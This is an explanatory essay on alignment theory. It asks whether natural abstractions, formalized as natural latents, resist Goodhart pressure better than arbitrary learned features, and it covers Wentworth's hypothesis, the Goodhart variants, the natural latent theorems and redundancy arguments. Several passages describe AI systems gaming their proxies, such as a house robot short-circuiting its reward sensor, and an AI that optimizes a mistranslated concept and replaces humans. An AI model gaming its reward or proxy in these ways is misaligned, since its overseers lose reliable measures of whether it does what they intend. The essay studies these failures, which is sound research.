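# Whether natural abstractions would resist Goodhart pressure better than arbitrary learned features

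## What is being compared, and where did the question come from?

A natural abstraction is a concept that summarizes some part of the world so efficiently that many different learners, human or artificial, come to use it. "Tree" and "temperature" are the usual examples. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

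The question comes from AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Machines can rarely measure what people really want (the target), so designers optimize a measurable stand-in (the proxy). Goodhart pressure is optimization strong enough to make the proxy diverge from the target. The question is whether, under that pressure, a proxy built on a natural abstraction would stay closer to the target than one built on an arbitrary feature that a single neural network happened to learn.

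### Features inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Programmers don't decide what the intermediate results, called activations, should represent, but some come to track recognizable things. A feature is one neuron, or a direction across several neurons, whose value tracks such a thing, for example by rising when there is a tree in the picture.

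*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model trained to match its data does better by representing the hidden variables that generated the data. To read out such a variable, researchers fit a probe, a small and deliberately simple predictor that takes the model's activations as input and returns the probability that the concept applies.

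Shared features recur across many networks. Other features are model-specific, and these are the "arbitrary learned features" in the question. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical survey, cites an early comparison in which several features of one network had no counterpart in others.

A search that uses a feature as its goal generates many candidate plans or outputs and keeps those that push the feature's value highest. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described the most radical version, which is to find the concept inside an AI that corresponds to what people want, find the internal process by which the AI searches for plans, and rewire that process to aim at the concept. This proposal assumes that the AI contains a search that someone can redirect and that human concepts exist inside the AI in usable form. Wentworth did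 not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

Milder versions already exist. Prasad and colleagues used probes as the reward for training Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google, to make fewer false statements of fact. One pair of probes finds doubtful claims in the model's text. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each claim, and a second pair of probes scores the retraction or correction. Those scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. The trained model, running with the claim-finding probes, was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. A companion summary, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, adds that the probes still worked as monitors after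 training.

A robot experiment had the opposite result. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes a program that chose among candidate movements from Octo, a robot-control network, by how strongly each one activated internal features associated with success. The program found movements with much higher feature scores, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, while the unmodified network had succeeded in all four. Choosing by random features also gave one success in four, so reshuffling the movements may itself have caused part of the damage. Four trials are also very few. The two experiments show that optimizing an internal feature is now an ordinary engineering option with mixed results, but neither compared a natural abstraction with a model-specific feature.

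### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) divided the hypothesis into three claims. One of them, "abstractability", is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. For example, a full description of a tree would list the position of every molecule, but an observer across a field can recover almost none of that information because the motion of the air in between adds too much noise. The observer can still learn a few facts about the tree's size, shape and kind.

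"Human-compatibility" is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. The word "tree", for example, stands for roughly the information that survives. "Convergence" is the claim that many different kinds of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries. Wentworth had some evidence for this from existing networks. Networks with various designs and training data, trained only to predict, often contain a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. A simulation of every molecule in the forest would predict just as well without containing such a neuron or direction. Wentworth's explanation is that real learners can't pass around that much information, so they use the summary instead.

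Wentworth also argued, in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that natural abstractions are approximately discrete: a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but no other natural concept is arbitrarily close to "tree". This matters for Goodhart's law because, if he is right, a designer who points roughly at the right concept gets exactly that concept. If concepts instead shade into one another, rough pointing leaves a small error for an optimizer to exploit.

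The 2023 survey *Natural Abstractions* illustrates the issue with a rotating gear. One learner might track the gear's speed and temperature, and another only a weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights gives a continuous family of possible concepts. People plainly do not think in such sums, but the survey notes that none of the theorems available in 2023 ruled them out or showed that different learners must converge. The case for the hypothesis rested more on examples and intuition than on proof.

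### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Goodhart was writing in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tend to collapse once a central bank uses them for control. The usual illustration is a story about Soviet planners who reward a factory for the number of nails it makes and get heaps of tiny, useless ones. When they switch to rewarding total weight, they get lumps of steel.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) consider a decision-maker who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and so selects states of the world where M passes some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection, or an action taken to raise M, destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. They distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect.

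Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact metric. If M is G plus random noise, selecting the states with the highest M tends to select for high noise as well as high G. For example, suppose an item at auction is worth $10 to everybody and each bidder's guess is off by a random amount. The winner is probably someone who guessed too high.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the world into conditions where no one has checked the metric. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a relationship between measured wind and storm damage that held on ordinary days breaks down in a hurricane.

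In causal Goodhart, intervening breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, wind measurements may correctly identify a good site for windmills, but building enough of them there slows the wind.

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may be legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

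Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, explains why a powerful optimizer makes all this worse. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. An optimizer that looks for the highest value of a proxy will tend to choose an option that the proxy overrates, even if the proxy is right on average and nobody is trying to cheat. In the entry's example, five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value are off by about $2 (one standard deviation). Five other actions are each worth *minus* $20, with estimates off by about $100. The best-looking of the bad five will on average appear to be worth about $96, and an agent that picks the highest estimate will choose a bad action roughly nine times in ten. Adding more options increases the expected error in the highest estimate.

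The curse does not always apply. Garrabrant observed that if the proxy and target are positively correlated and jointly follow a bell curve, picking the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high target value, though the result will fall somewhat short of what the proxy suggests. According to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

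Wentworth offers a partial answer in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), an essay on why alignment needs theory. Suppose a proxy is within some small amount ε of the target's value for every option. Then the target is at most ε below the proxy at the option with the highest proxy value, and the proxy is at most ε below the target at the truly best option. Maximizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of the target's value. A serious Goodhart failure needs a proxy that is badly wrong for some options and an optimizer that finds one of them. A defender of natural abstractions has to show that they are badly wrong for fewer options, or that those options are harder to reach.

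### From "Alignment By Default" to the disagreement with Yudkowsky

The hope goes back at least to Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), which asked whether ordinary machine learning might produce an aligned AI without special techniques. The first of the argument's two stages is that a network trained to predict the world has to predict people, whose values affect what they do, so it may well form a compact internal representation of human values, much as networks do of trees. Wentworth did not think values were natural in quite the same way, since a tree is an object and values are a property of humans. But humans "have values" in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, and Wentworth put the chance of a simple representation at about 70%.

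In the second stage, designers train the system further on data about what people want. Any such data is only a proxy, since it reflects how it was collected. But if the data is noisy enough, the system may score best by using the representation of human values it already has as a proxy for the data, without learning the quirks of the collection process. The data must be accurate enough to single out human values but too noisy for the system to learn those quirks, and Wentworth allowed that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He put the chance of success at this stage at 10–20%, given success in the first, and the chance for the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

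The proposal initially seemed unlikely to succeed. It was appealing because success would give the AI a basically correct model of human values, while rival methods would at best give it an approximation. Wentworth's main concern was an indirect Goodhart effect, in which people try various training schemes, keep the systems that seem to behave well, and thereby select for systems that look aligned.

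A year later, in the discussion of the 2021 post, Wentworth made the link to Goodhart's law explicit. He hoped a mature theory would let people specify concepts such as "strawberry on a plate" exactly enough that the specifications "wouldn't be prone to goodhart". An AI optimizing for a strawberry on a plate would then produce a real strawberry on a real plate, though it might still do terrible damage in the process.

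One reply in the same discussion pointed out that "strawberry" is ambiguous here. It can mean the summary held in a mind, which is a short list of properties, or whatever the real objects turn out to be on further study. The short list looks easy to game, since something can have every property on it and still be a poor strawberry. The second meaning is safer, but only because it defers to what people *would* conclude after much more investigation, and a designer can't read that off a network today. The objection seems right, and it applies to any experiment that optimizes a fixed reading of an internal feature. Such an experiment tests the reading, which can be bad even when the concept is natural.

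*Why Agent Foundations?* gave the hope its most general form. Wentworth's example there is a secure electronic device that leaks a radio signal. Even if engineers make sure the signal has zero correlation with the secrets inside, a clever adversary could still extract the secrets from subtler statistical patterns. But if the signal has zero mutual information with the secrets, the two are statistically independent, and no adversary can learn the secrets from the signal. Wentworth concluded that some formulations of a concept withstand unlimited optimization. A commenter objected that nobody can confirm exactly zero mutual information from a finite number of measurements. That is true of any physical device, though an engineer who knows how the device works can often bound the leak without measuring it exactly.

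Yudkowsky holds the opposing view, at least on Wentworth's reading. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) looked for a single difference in belief that would account for most of their other differences, and concluded that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects advanced AI to think in thoroughly alien concepts. Wentworth reasoned that if human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's own, an AI that cares about keeping humans around will care about its own version of "humans", and will replace people with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. The mistranslation might do no visible harm at first, but it would become fatal once the AI applied enough optimization for the difference to matter. Wentworth would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world, but gave Yudkowsky's side of this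 difference a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

Yudkowsky's reply was less absolute than that portrait. He expected AI systems to share some human concepts about the natural world, such as electrons, but to differ more from humans on concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, such as human values. He also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at *any* intended goal, even one the AI represents well. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed much on this, because he didn't have much faith in machine learning for that purpose either. The two therefore agree that a good concept inside the network is of little use if training attaches the system's goals to something else.

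### What "resist better" means

None of these texts defines the comparison precisely enough to test. Let V(x) be the true value of an option x, and let U(x) be the value a proxy assigns to it. Suppose we have two proxies for the same target on the same scale, one based on a natural abstraction and the other on a model-specific feature. Both have the same average error on the training distribution, the ordinary cases from which the networks learned. We run the same search with each proxy, over the same options and with the same computing budget. The gap is U(x) − V(x) at the option the search selects. The natural abstraction resists Goodhart pressure better if its gap is smaller on average, and the gap should stay smaller as the search gets stronger.

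Two proxies can be equally accurate on ordinary cases and still differ greatly when used to choose among many options. Suppose one proxy is off by exactly 1 unit on every option, while another is perfect on 99% of options and too high by 10 units on the remaining 1%. Their mean squared errors are identical. A search through 500 options will almost certainly include at least one that the second proxy overrates by 10 units, and if the options are otherwise similar in value, the search will choose one of these. With the first proxy, the error on the chosen option is still only 1 unit. The claim that natural abstractions resist Goodhart pressure is therefore about how a proxy's errors are distributed across options.

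The requirement of equal optimization also keeps experimenters from mistaking a feature that is hard to move for a robust one. A search that barely raises a feature will open only a small gap. It helps to record V itself alongside the gap, since a proxy is of little use if the gap stays small only because the search achieves little. The claim is also relative, so a natural abstraction could beat every model-specific feature and still fail long before the optimization becomes as strong as Wentworth and Yudkowsky have in mind.

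### Two properties under one name

The word "natural" covers two properties that need not occur together. The first is redundancy, which means that the same information is available in many places. The speed of a rotating gear is redundant because anyone can estimate it from any small patch of the gear, whereas the velocity of a single atom can't be estimated from anywhere else. The second is agreement, which means that different learners end up using the same concept. The 2023 survey treats these as separate hypotheses. So does *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay that compares agreement among learners to the similar bodies of sharks and dolphins. Both animals needed to swim fast, and both had a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but have a quite different shape. Learners might likewise agree because they share data, design and training pressures,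 and the agreement might then disappear when one of these changes or when optimization becomes strong.

Redundancy and agreement each suggest a different reason to expect resistance. Redundancy provides many separate readings of one concept, so an error in one might be caught by comparing it with the others. Agreement makes it less likely that a feature is an accident of one training run. But learners with similar training can also share a mistake. Ordinary image classifiers mostly agree with people about which photographs show apples, yet a barely noticeable change to the pixels can make a classifier report a toaster. Redundancy also does not guarantee agreement, since a weighted sum of the gear's speed and temperature is as redundant as either quantity alone, but nobody uses it as a concept.

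## What do the natural latent conditions guarantee?

Redundancy and agreement can occur separately, but a theorem connects them. Suppose a concept is redundant across two parts of the world and accounts for everything they have in common. Then any other learner who predicts those parts equally well and can explain why they are connected must have the information in the concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves this and bounds the error when the conditions hold only approximately.

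### Two agents with the same predictions

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have nothing in common internally, an old problem in the philosophy of science that W. V. O. Quine made famous. Yet people's concepts seem to match surprisingly well. A small child can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the child had to consider every conceivable meaning. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that would guarantee such a match between concepts.

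In the setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X1 and X2. An observable is a part of the world that a model predicts, such as one region of a gas or one batch of coin flips. Each model also contains a latent, a variable that the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain the observables, such as the bias of the coin. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2, but their latents may be completely different, and they may disagree about the rest of the world.

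Alice wants to know when she can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his latent could work out the value of hers. She knows nothing about how Bob thinks except that his latent fully explains the connection between X1 and X2.

### Mediation and redundancy

"Fully explains the connection" has an exact meaning, which is the first of the two conditions. A latent L *mediates* between the observables if they are independent of each other once L is fixed:

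P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L)

For example, if nobody knows whether a die is loaded, a run of sixes makes another six more likely. For someone who knows the die's exact bias, past rolls don't help predict future ones, so the bias mediates between them.

Real latents satisfy this only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of extra bits it takes to record outcomes from one distribution with a code built for another. Mediation holds to within ε if

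D_KL( P(L, X1, X2) ‖ P(L) P(X1 | L) P(X2 | L) ) ≤ ε

With two observables, this divergence equals I(X1; X2 | L), the amount of information X1 gives about X2 to someone who already knows L.

A latent is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it, so that L = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. For example, a bicycle's color is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows the color. The approximate version uses conditional entropy, H(L | Xi), which is the average uncertainty about L that remains after seeing Xi. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. Redundancy holds to within ε if H(L | Xi) ≤ ε for every i.

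An earlier post from the same project, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, leaves open whether a small conditional entropy also means that some function of the observable gives the latent's value with high probability. It does for latents with discrete values, because a standard inequality limits the error rate of the best guess to half the entropy in bits. For example, an entropy of 0.1 bits means an error rate of at most 5%.

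Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. The whole of X1 is a mediator, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant, because its value can be determined from any variable. A mediator can therefore contain far too much information, while a redundant latent can contain far too little. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, where the observables are the exact molecular states of two well-separated regions. Temperature is redundant because either region contains enough molecules to estimate it very precisely. It mediates because molecular motion is chaotic, so once the temperature is known, the details of one region don't help predict the details of the other. Equilibrium is essential, since a gas with a heater at one end has no single temperature.

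Not every pair of observables has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observables obey a constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and are otherwise independent. In the gas, the approximate constraint is that both regions yield the same temperature. Similarly, if a system conserves one quantity and scrambles everything else over time, the conserved quantity is an approximate natural latent between the system's early and late states.

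The choice of observables also matters. A single roll of a die provides almost no information about its bias, so the bias is not redundant across 1,000 separate rolls in the sense defined above. Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. Each half then yields roughly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias comes much closer to being a natural latent.

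### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

The central result, Theorem 1, concerns two latents over the same observables. Let M be a mediator, with mediation error ε_med, and let R be a redundant latent, with a redundancy error of at most ε_red for each observable. Then

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

If both errors are zero, M completely determines R. Intuitively, M contains all the information that X1 and X2 share, and R is part of that information because either one alone determines it.

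Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams of how the variables depend on one another. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* replaces the diagrams with a few lines of algebra. For two observables, the argument can run as follows.

1. Someone who knows M has uncertainty H(R | M) about R. Seeing X1 as well would reduce that uncertainty by I(R; X1 | M). It would leave at most ε_red, because X1 is almost enough to settle R without any help. So H(R | M) ≤ I(R; X1 | M) + ε_red.
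2. X2 is also almost enough to settle R. Given M, X1 therefore can't carry much more information about R than it does about X2, and the excess is at most ε_red. So I(R; X1 | M) ≤ I(X2; X1 | M) + ε_red.
3. The quantity I(X2; X1 | M) is the mediation error, which is at most ε_med. Adding the pieces gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias Carol doesn't know. She considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X1 and X2. The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent for anyone who knows it. The median of the first batch is the redundant latent.

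Carol can compute that median exactly from the first batch but can only guess it from the second, with an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits. A rough calculation shows why the uncertainty is so small. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03 on either side, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first median only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The probability of that is about 0.06. Her uncertainty is close to a full bit in that range and close to zero elsewhere.

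With ε_med = 0 and ε_red ≈ 0.058, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. This is useful because the median has one bit of uncertainty to begin with, but the bound is loose. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits. Tracking the two batches' redundancy errors separately tightens the bound to 0.058 bits, because the error for the first batch is zero.

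The reverse doesn't hold, because nobody can recover the bias from the median. Knowing only that heads came up more often leaves the two batches strongly correlated, so the median is redundant without being a mediator. The exact bias mediates perfectly, but 1,000 flips aren't enough to determine all its digits, so it is not fully redundant. Rounding the bias makes it more redundant, but coarser rounding leaves more correlation between the batches. Even in textbook examples, a natural latent is usually a compromise between the two conditions.

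### Smallest, largest and unique

Because a natural latent is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Any explanation of the connection between X1 and X2 must include at least the information it contains. It is also the largest redundant latent, because as a mediator it determines every other redundant latent, and it contains everything that someone could learn from either observable alone.

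If two latents over the same observables are both natural, each determines the other. They can differ only in how they represent the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If the conditions hold only approximately, with every error at most ε, each latent leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other.

The 2025 conditions also exclude the weighted sum of a gear's speed and temperature, which the older theorems could not. The sum is not a natural latent over patches of the gear because it fails to mediate between them. Someone who knows only the sum doesn't know the speed or the temperature separately, so they could still learn about one patch by looking at another.

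The speed and temperature together are a natural latent in this case, but so is any other encoding of the same information, such as their sum paired with their difference. The uniqueness result therefore applies to the shared information as a whole and does not divide it into the separate concepts that people use. This matters for alignment because a designer usually wants to specify one concept, such as temperature, rather than everything the patches of a gear have in common.

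### The only latents with guaranteed translation

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of X1 and X2, and both of their latents mediate. Theorem 2 shows that Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

One direction follows from the previous results, since every mediator determines a natural latent. For the other direction, Bob could use all of X1 as his latent, since X1 is always a valid mediator. If Alice's latent must still be a function of his, she must be able to compute it from X1 alone. Bob could also use all of X2, so she must be able to compute it from X2 alone as well. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition. The proof also has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise she could use a constant, which is a function of any latent but carries no information.

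Theorem 2 shows only that no other latent is guaranteed to be shared with every possible Bob. A real Bob is unlikely to memorize one half of the data and use that as a concept, so Alice and Bob may share many concepts that are not natural latents.

Bob's latent may also include everything in his model. Theorem 2 guarantees that the latent contains Alice's concept, but not that Bob represents the concept separately. If Bob is a neural network, the concept need not correspond to a single neuron or direction that an engineer would want to use as a feature.

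Wentworth and Lorell expect real systems to represent natural latents explicitly. Wentworth's earlier point about limited information suggests that a system that has to predict one observable from another should tend to pass along only the smallest mediator. A system that has to keep working when any one input fails should tend to rely on information available from several inputs. Both arguments are plausible, and the second comes close to a reason for expecting resistance to Goodhart pressure. But Wentworth and Lorell present them as intuitions, and neither is part of a theorem.

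### What the critics found missing

In their 2023 survey, *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner admired the project but thought that important parts of the theory were missing. Wentworth agreed about most of those parts. The 2025 paper, which presents these theorems in their present form, fills some of the gaps.

One complaint was that the main theorems described infinite limits. An early result called the Telephone Theorem concerns information that passes down a long chain of variables. In the limit of infinite distance, the chain either conserves a piece of information perfectly or loses it completely. But useful concepts apply at ordinary distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to somebody a few feet away, even though noise wipes it out over much longer distances. Wentworth accepted this criticism and later said that the finite case was harder than he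 had expected. The 2025 theorems largely close this gap, because they apply to as few as two observables and have explicit error bounds. The 2025 paper also largely closes a second gap. The survey had found only informal arguments for the claims about smallest latents, and the paper proves its versions in full.

The critics also objected that whether information is redundant depends on how someone divides the world into variables. In their example, two particles on a line are either both to the left of a certain point or both to the right. If the variables are the two positions, the side is redundant because either position reveals it. But a physicist could also describe the system by its center of mass and the distance between the particles. Knowing the distance doesn't help find the center of mass, so the side is no longer redundant.

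Wentworth replied that physics strongly favors some divisions over others. Causes act locally, and an agent's sensors sit in particular places, so variables that mix distant regions of space are not sensible starting points. One critic answered that physicists routinely describe large groups of particles by their center of mass, which seems sensible. Locality probably rules out most bizarre divisions, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one. Wentworth and Lorell assume in the 2025 paper that Alice and Bob divide the world in the same way, so the paper does not settle the matter.

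Another objection was that information theory ignores computation. Some functions turn each message into a unique scrambled version, which preserves all the information, but no feasible computation can recover the original. Wentworth agreed entirely and said that this had become his main focus. The 2025 theorems still have this gap. They guarantee that Alice's latent is *some* function of Bob's, but that function might be impossible to compute in practice. This may be the most serious limitation for an engineer who wants to find a human concept inside an AI.

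The older theorems did not prove convergence or discreteness, or show that abstractions are small compared with the systems they describe. Wentworth had once called the claim about size "basically proven" and conceded that he had been overexcited. The 2025 paper makes progress on convergence, but only for agents that already satisfy its assumptions. It does not address discreteness or size. For example, if X1 is a string of a million random bits and X2 is a copy of it, the natural latent is the entire string, so it is no smaller than X1 or X2.

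### Natural latents with noise in them

The definition of redundancy has changed. In a draft dated March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker condition, which required only that dropping any one observable would lose no information about the latent, even if the remaining observables did not determine its value. Latents of this kind are called stochastic because they can contain random noise. For example, a stochastic natural latent would still qualify if an unrelated coin flip were added to it.

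The noise made the theorems weaker. Two agents' natural latents could contain different coin flips, so neither latent fully determined the other, and they matched only in what they implied about the observables. The draft also had to assume that Alice's and Bob's latents were independent given the observables. The September version requires latents to be deterministic, meaning that each observable determines the latent, at least approximately. This removes the noise and the extra assumption and strengthens the conclusion to the one in Theorem 1, but fewer latents qualify.

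Wentworth and Lorell thought they had avoided this loss of generality. In August 2025 they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which offered a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors at most about nine times as large. The online version of the September paper, *Natural Latents*, first cited this result to show that the new definition lost no generality. An update then reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found a fatal flaw in the proof. The flaw did not affect Theorems 1 and 2, which concern deterministic latents directly, but it left open how often such latents exist.

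Lorell settled the question a year later, after about a month of work with AI models. In August 2026 he published a new proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of the best stochastic one, where C is a fixed constant. The first proof gave C = 1,771, and later contributors, also working with AI, brought it down to 96. Numerical experiments suggest the smallest possible C is around 2.

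The size of C determines how useful the result is. With C = 96, if a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, then a deterministic one exists with an error of at most about 0.1 bits. If the stochastic error is 0.1 bits, the limit rises to 9.6 bits, which is too loose to guarantee anything for most everyday concepts. If the true constant is near 2, the two definitions are almost interchangeable in practice.

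### What the theorems leave out

Every condition in these theorems is defined for one probability distribution and one division of the world into parts. The theorems require Alice and Bob to agree exactly on the distribution, and approximate agreement may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two distributions about 50 bits apart whose natural latents differ by a million bits. The errors are also averages over the distribution. In the coin example, nearly all of the 0.058 bits come from the few coins that are almost fair. An optimizer that could choose the coin might choose one of those, and the average would then be a poor guide to the error.

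The theorems don't cover optimization or intervention. Alice and Bob predict X1 and X2 but never act on them. Suppose X1 and X2 are two copies of the same newspaper. The printed text is a natural latent because it can be recovered from either copy, and the smudges on one copy are unrelated to those on the other. If someone then changes a headline on one copy with a pen, the two headlines no longer match, and the theorems give no rule for choosing between them.

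Value is absent too. A natural latent summarizes what parts of the world have in common, whether or not anybody cares about it.

The conditions also don't limit how easily someone could disturb an estimate of the latent made from one observable. Suppose X1 and X2 are long strings of random bits, unrelated except that the number of ones is either even in both or odd in both. Whether that number is even or odd is then a natural latent that satisfies both conditions exactly, but flipping any single bit of X1 reverses the estimate made from X1.

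## Why might a redundantly encoded concept have fewer errors to exploit?

The theorems about natural latents don't cover optimization, but redundancy suggests an argument about it. Suppose an optimizer's job is to raise a reading of a gear's speed. It could tamper with one patch of metal, but that patch's reading would then no longer match the others. To raise every reading, it must either fake each patch separately or make the gear turn faster. With enough patches, turning the gear faster is easier, so the optimizer does what its designers wanted.

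Redundancy protects a concept from random errors. *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, an early essay by Wentworth, describes discarding the data from one patch of a gear and randomly drawing new data consistent with the other patches. The new data still matches the gear's speed because the other patches contain that information. The result of a coin flip has only two copies if it is stored in the coin and one written note. If each redraw has a 10% chance of error, about a hundred rounds erase the original result. With many copies, the information is lost much more slowly.

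Unlike an accident, an optimizer searches for the easiest route. Researchers have studied the same problem in how people respond to scoring rules. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) observe in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* that people typically turn to dishonest actions when these are easier than genuine effort. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) considers a rule that adds up weighted features. Each person works on whichever feature raises the score most for the effort required. If that feature is a real improvement, the evaluator can use the true standard without worrying about gaming.

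Redundancy can make this condition easier to meet. Suppose the score is the average of nine readings, and faking one reading by one unit costs $1. Raising the average by one unit this way costs $9, so if changing the real thing by one unit costs $5, the optimizer will change the real thing. With four readings or fewer, it would fake them instead. But if a single $2 trick raises every reading by one unit, faking is cheaper regardless of the number of readings.

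*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of the argument for programs that learn from rewards. In the usual setup, a program learns the reward of a situation only by being in it. A house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot gets no other information about the shower, so nothing contradicts the reading.

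Everitt and colleagues then let the program learn about each situation from other situations as well. If at most q sources are corrupt and more than 2q sources report on a situation, a majority vote gives the true reward. For example, five sources are enough if no more than two are corrupt, because at least three will agree on the true reward. The theorem depends mainly on the limit on q, which a strong optimizer has a strong incentive to break.

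### What averaging can and can't do

A toy model, which comes from no published source, shows how much redundancy can help. Let the true value of an option vary from one option to the next with variance 1, following a bell curve. Each reading equals the true value plus an error, which also follows a bell curve with variance 1 and is unrelated to the true value. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two readings, so that ρ = 0 means unrelated errors and ρ = 1 means identical ones. If a search picks options by the average of n readings, then

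error variance of the average = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

real share of the apparent gain = 1 / (1 + error variance)

With one reading, the error variance is 1 and half of the apparent gain is real. The table also shows the average result when a search picks the best-looking of 1,000 options. With a perfect proxy, the search would find an option worth about 3.2.

| Readings | Error correlation | Real share of gain | True value of chosen option | Gap between proxy and true value |
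|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 90% | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 64% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 67% | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Averaging nine independent readings removes most of the gap. If the readings' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of each error's variance comes from a component that all the readings share, which averaging can't remove. Averaging nine such readings then reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones would, and adding more readings can't reduce it further than two independent ones would.

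Panels of AI judges show this limit in practice. Developers often ask several language models to vote on an answer, hoping that their mistakes will cancel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on language-inference questions that 100 people had also answered. The average error correlation was 0.39 on the main dataset, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 models still supplied only about two effective votes.

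More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate on one benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. These figures describe ordinary errors, since nobody was trying to fool the judges.

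The toy model doesn't compare the two proxies fairly, because a fair comparison requires them to be equally accurate on ordinary cases, and the average of nine readings is much more accurate than one reading. A single model-specific feature with one ninth of each reading's error variance would do exactly as well as the average of nine independent readings. When errors are normally distributed and independent of the true value, redundancy helps only by improving ordinary accuracy. Any further advantage must come from rare, large errors or from errors that someone causes on purpose.

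### Rare but enormous errors

In a bell curve, extreme values become rare very quickly. Of the values more than four standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1% are more than five above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why this matters for optimization. Suppose we select for a very high score, where the score is the true value plus an error. If both follow bell curves, a high score most likely comes from a fairly high value and a fairly high error, because an extreme in either is very unlikely. If the error has the heavier tail, a high score most likely comes from an ordinary value and a very large error. In that case, moderate selection still improves the result, but stronger selection undoes the improvement.

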